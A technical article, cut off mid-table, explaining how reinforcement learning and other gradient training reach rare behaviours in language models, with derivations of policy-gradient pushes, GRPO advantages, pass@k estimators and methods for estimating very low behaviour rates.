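# Which behaviours gradient-based training can reach from a given starting point

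## What it means for training to reach a behaviour

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A training run starts with some initial weights, scores the network's performance, calculates which small change in the weights would improve the score, makes that change, and repeats the cycle thousands of times or more. The calculation produces a gradient, which lists how fast the score would change if each weight moved a little. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so training may never produce a behaviour, even one that the network is capable of and that would earn the best possible score.

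Multiplication is a small, well-studied case. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers and write down only the answer. A two-layer network got about 1% of the products right, and continuing to 60 passes through the data did not help. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, and stalled on the four in between. A twelve-layer network did no better. Yet the same two-layer design reached 100% when the training examples spelled out the intermediate sums at first and then dropped them a few at a time. It reached 99% when the researchers instead added the running sum behind each digit as a second training target. So weights that multiply correctly exist for this network, but ordinary training did not reach them.

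Researchers disagree about why it stalls. Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to the need to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to how the task is laid out, since each step of school multiplication needs only two digits and a carry. As evidence, the paper reports that a model with 321 parameters learned those local rules and then multiplied numbers 683 times longer than its training examples without error. Under either explanation, training still fails with the ordinary set-up.

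### Policies, rewards and the stages of training

A policy is the rule, set by a model's weights, that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an action can mean a single token or a whole answer. An attempt is one complete try at a problem, sampled from the current policy. Sampling means drawing at random with the policy's own probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ.

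A reward is a number that scores an attempt, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A loss is a number that training is meant to lower, such as a penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. One gradient step changes all the weights slightly, in the direction that raises the average reward or lowers the loss. The starting model is the model, with its particular weights, that a training run begins with.

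A language model goes through several such runs, and each run after the first starts from the weights the previous one left. Pretraining starts from random weights and lowers the loss on predicting the next token of a vast body of text. Demonstration training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of answers supplied from outside, which can include answers the model would never have written. Reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts, raising the probability of those that score well.

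The order of training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes pretraining in several phases, then training on demonstrations, then tuning on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. It also describes a run of reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, put reinforcement learning before demonstrations. The team pretrained its largest model, with 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens and continued with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. It then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and finished with demonstrations. "Starting model" therefore describes a model's role in a run, and anyone who asks what a run can reach has to say which weights it began with.

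### The push on each action

The simplest policy that shows how reinforcement learning works has one situation and a few actions. It keeps an adjustable score θᵢ for each action i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If action i earns reward rᵢ, the policy's average reward is

J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ

Raising θᵢ by a small amount raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The effect on the average reward is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its reward:

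∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The push on an action is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Take three actions with these values, for which the average reward is 0.46:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.041 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.005 |

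C is by far the best action, but the mediocre, common action A gets almost seven times the push, because C's small probability weakens its signal however large the reward.

In this toy setting, C does win in the end. The research group Geodesic, which used the same formula to study how a policy's starting probabilities shape what it learns, notes that exact and continuous gradient training always reaches the highest-reward action eventually. But in problems with many decisions in a row, this can take a very long time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that, even with exact gradients and a favourable start, the number of steps can grow as the number of situations raised to a power, and that this power grows exponentially with how far ahead the rewards matter. Training on any real budget would not reach a behaviour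 that takes that many steps.

A language model's answers share weights instead of having separate scores as in the toy, so a push on one answer also moves others. Unlike in the toy, nobody can list every answer the model might write, so the run has to estimate the push from samples. For each sampled attempt, the training program finds the direction in the weights that would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies that direction by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the problem makes the estimate less noisy without changing the push on average.

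Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group, meaning several attempts at the same problem. In the plainest version,

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the mean reward of its group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

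The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a lone success among eight counts for about 2.6 instead of 0.875. According to Lambert, dropping the division removes a bias towards problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, but also gives less weight to rare successes, which may be the most worth learning from.

### Reach as a probability over runs

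A run reaches a behaviour if the trained policy shows it at a stated rate, for instance in at least half of its attempts at fresh problems. One run gives little evidence of how reachable a behaviour is, because the result depends partly on which attempts the policy happens to sample and on the order of the problems. A behaviour is more reachable the more often repeated runs reach it from the same starting model, with the same reward, method and budget. Changing any of those four may change the probability that a run reaches the behaviour.

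Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this directly in text puzzles. They pretrained small language models on 9 million games in which a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, as when a key opens a locked chest. In some games the key never works, and the player has to switch to another tool, such as a hammer. They controlled how often the pretraining games showed a timely switch, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for getting out of the room. In 53 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch for all nine test obstacles. In 138 it learned to switch for none, and in the other 19 it learned to switch for some.

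The conditions of the run moved those odds a long way:

- **Starting model.** With the switch in 1 of 23 relevant pretraining decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. With the switch in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 did.
- **Method.** At the more favourable of those two levels, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 attempts, and three of ten with groups of 64, although both made the same total number of attempts.
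- **Budget.** The 1-in-232 switch, which no run had learned, appeared in 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times as much training.

After the 90 failures, it would have been reasonable to conclude that training could not find the behaviour, but for the 1-in-232 switch that would have been wrong. Like any such figures, these also depend on a stated rate. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted an obstacle as learned when the probability of switching rose by more than 0.05, and a run as successful when it learned more than half of the nine obstacles. Few runs learned a middling number of obstacles, so a somewhat different cut-off for that number would have changed little.

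The same is true of pretraining. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size either solve certain tasks reliably or fail them entirely, depending on their random initial weights, and the share that succeeds rises with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argued that the apparently sudden arrival of abilities in larger models hides this kind of split between runs.

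Some papers use "reach" for quantities other than the share of runs that end with the behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues use it for the chance that a single attempt by the starting model switches tools and wins. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, uses it for a net score, which is what the trained model scores on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus what the starting model scores on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight.

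### Representation, reward and search

A trained model may lack a behaviour because the network cannot represent it, the reward does not favour it, or training failed to find it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a larger training budget helps only with the last.

Whether a model can represent a behaviour at all sometimes has an exact answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points in a graph. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly on graphs up to 3^L links across, but not on wider ones. So no amount of training can make a two-layer model perfect on graphs more than nine links across. Within the limit, the training data determine whether the network learns the real algorithm or a shortcut based on how many links each point has, which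 often gives the right answer on typical random graphs.

What the reward favours can change with the situation. In the puzzle world, when a lock has a 5% chance of having changed, one failure of the key is only weak evidence that it has, so trying the key again is the better choice. Reinforcement learning cut the models' probability of switching after one failure from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching is the better choice, and its probability rose from 56% to 77%. Switching after one failure became rarer because the reward favoured trying again, not because the search failed to find switching.

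Multiplication and parity are both cases where training fails to find a solution. Parity is the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any single digit changes the right answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long inputs, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many strings for which no single flip changes its output. The paper concludes that training from a random start cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough, even though transformers can express it.

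### The landscape picture and its limits

Researchers often picture training as movement over a landscape, in which position stands for the weights and height for the reward. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example small enough to draw exactly. There are two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, the probability of choosing "right" in whichever state it is in. If play begins on the left and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the average cost works out as

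cost = 1 + 1.9θ − 2.7θ²

A policy that always chooses right (θ = 1) has a loss of 0.2, and one that always chooses left (θ = 0) has a loss of 1. Between them, the loss peaks at about 1.33 when θ = 0.35, because a policy that seldom chooses right is penalised for crossing over and then usually penalised again for coming straight back. Gradient descent starting at θ = 0.2 therefore moves to θ = 0 and stays there.

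Four terms describe such shapes:

- A **plateau** is a region where the reward hardly changes with the weights, so that the gradient is close to zero. A softmax policy sits on one when a single action has nearly all the probability.
- A **valley** is a stretch of lower reward on a given path between two policies, like the costly middle values of θ.
- A **barrier** is the largest rise in loss, or fall in reward, along a stated path between two trained models, relative to the endpoints. Measured from the left end of the example, it is 0.33.
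- A **basin** is the set of starting weights from which training ends at the same solution. Here every start below about 0.35 belongs to the basin of "always left".

Whether a valley or barrier blocks training depends on which paths the weights allow. Bhandari and Russo show that the trap disappears, with the task and its penalties unchanged, if the policy can set a separate probability in each state and training begins often enough in every state that matters. The extra adjustable number gives training a path around the trap.

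This is also why drawings of landscapes mislead. A drawing shows only two directions to move in, while a large model has billions. A point traps training only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If a coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each direction, the chance of it curving up in all of just twenty directions would be about one in a million. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reviews a more careful version of this argument for random functions. In high dimensions, nearly all of their flat points with high error are saddle points, where some direction leads down, rather than minima. Trained networks are not random functions, however, and a saddle can still slow training for a long time because the loss around it is nearly flat.

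Saddles rarely look like saddles when the loss landscape is projected onto two random directions. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows that, on average, they appear as minima, maxima or almost flat regions. A loss curve that stops falling is also ambiguous. When their multiplication model stopped improving on the middle digits, Bai and colleagues took this as a sign of a local optimum, but the stall alone would look much the same on a plateau or near a saddle.

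## Measuring how often the starting model already shows the behaviour

Training pushes on an answer in proportion to its probability, so predicting a run requires knowing how often the starting model already gives that answer. Because the model samples its answers, a rate is more useful than a yes-or-no judgement of whether it can show a behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate as the probability that an output sampled for a fixed query shows a specified behaviour.

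Testing a model with one answer per question can miss almost all of its rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When 10,000 answers were sampled per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

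### Setting up the count

Counting requires a definition of the behaviour that a checker can apply to every attempt. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used exact text patterns, such as the presence of a Chinese character, and drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model, enough to measure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Most behaviours need a looser checker, often another language model acting as judge, and its mistakes limit how low a rate it can measure. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of questions sampled 10,000 times, even if every answer were harmless. Some of the 74.0% above may therefore be judge error, a problem that Angell and colleagues acknowledge. When flagged answers are this rare, a person should read them to check that they show the behaviour.

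The attempts should use the same prompts, token limit and temperature as training. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At 1, the model samples each token with the probability it assigns to it, and lower values approach greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 maths problems that a model failed under greedy decoding but solved after training. The starting model's sampled attempts at these problems were already right 23.5% of the time.

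Researchers also need to record the rate for each problem separately. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three series of up to 256 attempts at each problem and noted where the first right answer appeared. They then sorted the problems into five groups, from those solved at the first attempt to those unsolved after 256. These groups are rough, because the position of the first success is largely luck. In any one series, a problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of being solved within eight attempts and about an 8% chance of remaining unsolved after 256. Counting all the successes gives a steadier estimate for the same number of attempts.

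### The pass@k estimator

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Given n attempts of which c were right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them leave out both right ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

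The formula is unbiased, or right on average, because any k of the n independent attempts are a fair sample of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such choices. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this and shows that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. Estimates for k larger than n therefore require extrapolation, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Even n = k is a poor choice, because the estimate for each problem can then only be 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making n at least two to four times k.

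The shortcut of putting the observed rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show. This happens because an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.67 instead of 0.78.

Calculating pass@k from the average rate over many problems is a worse mistake. If the model's success rate is 20% on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is 10%, which gives a pass@50 above 99%. The true figure is 50%, because the model fails the second half however many attempts it gets.

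The same formula works for a behaviour if c counts the attempts that both show the behaviour and earn the reward. If k is the group size used in training, the formula then gives the chance of a successful group, one in which at least one attempt does both.

### What zero successes prove

If c is zero, the formula gives zero for every k, which is misleading. A behaviour with rate p fails to appear in n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

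p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 200 attempts the limit is 1.5%.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

A rate of 1.5% may be more than enough. At that starting rate, a run that makes 100,000 attempts at such problems would produce 1,500 successes, and even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, longer training usually taught the tool switch, which the starting model made in 1 of every 232 chances. At that rate, a sample of 200 chances would contain no switches 42% of the time.

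Pooling attempts across problems tightens the upper limit on the average success rate, but not on the rate for each problem. Zero successes in 200 attempts at each of 100 problems puts the average rate below about 0.015%, but one problem could still have a rate of 1.5% if the other 99 were at zero. Plain sampling needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once.

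### When the measured rate is wrong

An attempt that runs out of tokens before its final answer counts as a failure, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of answers, and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 tokens, the limit cut off 3.0% of answers, and accuracy was 92.04%. Doubling the limit again to 1,024 added only 1.14 points. Long chains of reasoning need much higher limits. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that lowering the limit for an untrained Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of attempts hitting the lower limit.

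Any report of a measured rate should therefore include the share of attempts that were cut off. If that share is high, measuring again with a larger limit shows how much the first measurement underestimated the model's ability. If training keeps the short limit, it will still start from the lower rate.

**Prompts and answer formats.** Du and colleagues gave a small model maths problems and counted an answer as correct only if it was right and in a particular wrapper. The model used the wrapper in 9.2% of its answers, and its accuracy under this strict rule was 5.0%. They then added a few directions associated mainly with formatting to the model's internal activations, without changing its weights. Use of the wrapper rose to 60.0% and strict accuracy to 19.2%, while accuracy with the format ignored changed only modestly. Grading the same answers with and without the format requirement helps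 show whether a model lacks the skill or is only leaving out the wrapper, which a clearer prompt might fix.

The measured rate can also depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the model Phi-4 went from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most effective of the 25 rewordings. A rate near one in a million is hard to estimate precisely from 1,000 samples, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the high-rate rewordings do draw harmful answers quickly. A rate measured on one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a training set that uses another.

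Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess. On a four-option question, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) raises the same problem with large k in mathematics, where graders usually check only the final answer.

One remedy is to count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses this count in the usual formula and calls the result CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had correct reasoning, the estimate for five attempts would drop from 0.78 to 0.50.

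It is hard to find a judge that can tell whether a right answer came from sound reasoning or a guess. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that CoT-Pass@k differed from ordinary pass@k on the older model used in the original work, but added almost nothing on current ones. Raising the token limit changed pass@64 by more than fifty points, while the gap between the two measures stayed at zero. This could mean that current models rarely guess, or that the judge approves any reasoning that leads to a right answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the judge on solutions with known errors.

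### Behaviours made of many steps

If a behaviour takes ten steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the whole behaviour succeeds in 0.5^10 of attempts, or about 0.1%. There is then an 82% chance that none of 200 attempts succeeds. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the overall rate rises to 2.8%, or about six successes in 200 attempts. A moderate change in each step can therefore make a behaviour that would probably have gone unseen appear several times in the same sample.

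Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the success rate for the whole task only if each step's rate is measured on attempts that got through the earlier steps. If all ten steps depend on one early insight that half the attempts have, half the attempts may finish, even though each step measured on its own also succeeds half the time.

Starting the model from prepared intermediate states makes the later steps measurable. It can also give a much tighter upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published evaluation in which a model failed ten times at each of four milestones. Forty failures at a whole task would put its success rate below 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. When the same forty failures are spread over four milestones, multiplying the worst-case success rates for the milestones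 puts the rate for the whole task below about 0.006%.

All of that gain comes from assuming that every success passes through the four milestones in order and that the model does no better from states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones. The result also depends on how much progress a failure erases. Given the record, the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 single-step tries if each failure sends the model back to the start, but for only 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed.

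The assumption about order often fails. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with 100 complete attempts at each of ten tasks. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task when they counted only attempts that gave the right milestone answers in the right order, and for seven tasks when they counted any attempt with the right final answer. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low because the model had found other ways to reach the answer.

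They found a larger bias in a method where an expert picks the first helpful continuation from a ranked list at each step. Choosing the i-th option multiplies the estimated rate by 1/(i(i+1)). Even choosing the top option halves the estimate, so the estimate for ten steps that the model always gets right would be about 0.1%.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

The alternative to sampling that takes the least compute is to calculate the probability of one example of the behaviour under the model, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Jones and colleagues note that this takes a single pass through the network but may not reflect how likely the behaviour is in general. It gives a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, often a very loose one. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000, even if the model solves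 the problem most of the time using different wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tightens the bound somewhat by counting near variants of the text.

Jones and colleagues also supplied the opening of an answer and measured the probability of the key word that should follow. This gives higher figures, which can greatly overestimate what the model does unaided because it did not have to produce the opening itself.

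Importance sampling draws from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each success counts as p/q, where p is the answer's probability under the starting model and q its probability under the altered one:

estimated rate = average of (p/q) × (1 for a success, 0 otherwise)

Researchers can estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour by sampling from an altered version that shows it more often, then correcting for the difference. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to give a particular successful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. Angell and colleagues used this method, altering the activations of their target models, to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. The estimate is right on average if the altered model can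 produce every answer that the original can, but with a limited sample it will usually be too low if the altered model seldom produces some kinds of success.

Xun and colleagues tested how closely the successes of such altered models match the starting model's own. Prompting and altering activations took little compute, but the successes they produced remained very different from the starting model's, even with more compute. Fine-tuning on real successes gave a closer match, but only after about a million model runs, most of them used to find those successes by plain sampling.

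Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours without using an altered model. They pause a batch of answers partway through, group them by how promising they look, then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the estimate is right on average even if the sorting is poor.

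How useful a single estimate is still depends on the sorting rule. For a behaviour with a rate of about 1 in 80,000 in a very small story-writing model, 14,336 plain samples would contain no example 84% of the time. The method returned zero in 2.9% of runs with a good sorting rule and in 91.2% with random sorting. With the good rule, the estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but their standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000. Plain sampling would be about as precise with twice as many samples, so a single run still gives little more than the order of magnitude.

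Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied even rarer events, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion over randomly drawn inputs. Their method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten events. They compared it with older methods, some of which search for inputs that trigger the event. These often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Another older method, which recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent, avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the lowest rates. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to start a training run, because it looks like proof that the behaviour is absent.

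## Working out whether the training signal can strengthen the behaviour

Given a starting rate, a short calculation shows roughly how long training takes to raise it. The simplest case has two answers, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0, with a separate adjustable score for each. If the right answer has probability p, the average reward is also p. The push on the right answer is then p(1 − p), and the wrong answer gets the same push downwards. With exact gradients and very small steps, the probability grows at the rate

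dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

A small p slows learning twice over: it weakens the push on the scores, and it makes the probability respond less to any change in them. Solving the equation gives

time from p to one half = 1/(2p) − 1/(2(1 − p)) + ln((1 − p)/p)

When an answer is rare, the first term is much larger than the others, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the time needed. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 506 units would take 5,060 steps of size 0.1.

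Training on demonstrations of the right answer raises that answer's logit at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of giving it. This rate is close to its maximum when the answer is rare, so the training time needed to make the answer common grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, taking p at the start of training.

| Starting probability | Time to one half, reward training | Time to one half, demonstration training |
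|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 7.4 |

The comparison flatters demonstrations in one respect, since somebody has to know the right answer in order to supply it.

The first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%, takes half of the 506 units, and almost 90% of them pass before the probability reaches 1%. A reward curve that stays flat for most of a run is therefore weak evidence that the run is failing.

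Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with any number of actions, the average reward after t steps is within 1/(c²t) of the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. The theorem assumes exact gradients, one situation, a separate score for each action, rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed step size. If c is 0.001, it guarantees nothing for the first million steps, although actual progress may be faster. Mei and colleagues also show that the size of the gradient is a poor guide to the room for improvement. If three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy chooses the best one 0.1% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly, its average reward is almost a full point below the best possible, but the length of its gradient is only about 0.0012.

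### Rewards that barely vary

Language models do not have a separate score for each answer, but they have a version of the same weakness. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any single prompt

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's output scores respond to its weights. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that a softmax turns the network's scores into token probabilities. It applies to the exact gradient, which is averaged over every possible answer. If all the likely answers earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is low or high.

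With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.001 that is about 0.03, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives 0.1. The gradient in the two-answer case is a hundred times smaller, so the theorem's upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual gradient. The factor L makes the bound even looser for answers thousands of tokens long.

Razin and colleagues extend the result to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Adam, the usual method for choosing step sizes, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards barely vary still contributes little compared with the others.

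Slow learning on such prompts could also come from poor sampling. To rule this out, the researchers trained image and text classifiers with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient. In pretraining, each example had several labels that counted as correct, some of them chosen at random. Reward training then rewarded only one label. If that label had counted as correct in pretraining, the network learned it easily. If it had not, reward training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while demonstration training quickly reached the maximum.

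They also proved a gap in training time for linear models with a small learning rate and orthonormal inputs, so no two examples share any features. Reward training takes at least on the order of 1/s² time, where s is the reward's initial standard deviation, while demonstration training takes at most on the order of ln(1/s). For a rare success, s² is proportional to p, so this is the same contrast as in the table.

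The times in the table assume that examples share nothing, but in a real model, practice on easy problems can raise the success rate on hard ones. The times are therefore too long for a rare behaviour that shares skills with common, rewarded ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this effect for tasks of mixed length (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards). In its analysis, large jumps in difficulty produce long plateaus that end suddenly, while moderate jumps let progress pass more smoothly from one length to the next.

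### Groups without a signal

A real run has to estimate the gradient from a handful of attempts. A group of G attempts has a mixture of right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

which *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls the prompt's learnability. For groups of 8 this is 99% when p is one half, but only 0.8% when p is 0.001 or 0.999. All other groups have equal rewards and, under GRPO, teach nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, recommends logging the share of such groups from the first step. The average reward then shows whether the problems are too hard or too easy.

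Some methods give rare successes extra weight. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out which function each method optimises when rewards are 0 or 1 and attempts are independent. The simplest method optimises p, the probability that an attempt is correct. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct attempts, optimises a function close to log p. GRPO with division by the standard deviation optimises one close to arcsin √p. All three functions rise with p, so on a single question the methods favour the same final policy and differ only in how fast they approach it.

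In the two-answer case, climbing log p gives exactly the push of demonstration training, and climbing 2 arcsin √p cuts the wait at p = 0.001 from 506 units to 32, but reaching these speeds takes enormous groups of attempts. The formulas of Davis and Recht imply that, with groups of M attempts, rejection sampling multiplies the plain push by (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which is never more than M. For GRPO with groups of 8, the multiplier for a rare answer is about 2.6, and the same wait is a little under 200 units.

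*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an approximate law for the group size needed to come within 10% of the large-group gradient. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the group needs about 1,250 attempts. Reweighting makes better use of the successes in a sample but cannot make up for missing ones. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce right answers, no version of the method makes progress.

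### Counting successful groups

The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show how many successes a run needs to learn the rare tool switch, at least in one small world. In an ordinary room, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed room, only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, so the player has to infer which room it is in. If 5% of rooms are changed, the probability of a changed room after k failures of the key is

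0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one move left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so switching is better only after the second failure. The researchers made this switch rare by adding pretraining games in which the player keeps using the key until it has failed four times.

Before reinforcement learning began, they calculated the probability qᵢ that one attempt at problem i would switch in time and win. They used the model's exact action probabilities at the decisions that mattered, because ordinary sampling would almost never have caught the rarest switches. The expected number of successful groups is

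D = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

where N is the group size and the sum runs over every group in the run, including repeats of the same problem. Across 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of learning the switch. About 10 gave odds of one in ten, and about 80 gave nine in ten. The fitted curve is close to

chance of learning = 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5)

If every successful group had the same independent chance of setting off learning, the power would be 1 instead of 1.5. We would expect a higher power if early successes make later ones more likely, though the fit alone does not prove that they do.

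Take a behaviour that wins in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and a run of 10,000 groups of 8. Each group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%, so the run can expect about 80 successful groups. In the puzzle world that would give about nine chances in ten. The answer changes if the same average rate comes from a few problems:

| Arrangement of 80,000 attempts | Successful groups if every problem has a 0.1% rate | Successful groups if 1 problem in 100 has a 10% rate and the rest zero |
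|---|---|---|
| 10,000 groups of 8 | 80 | 57 |
| 1,250 groups of 64 | 78 | 12 |

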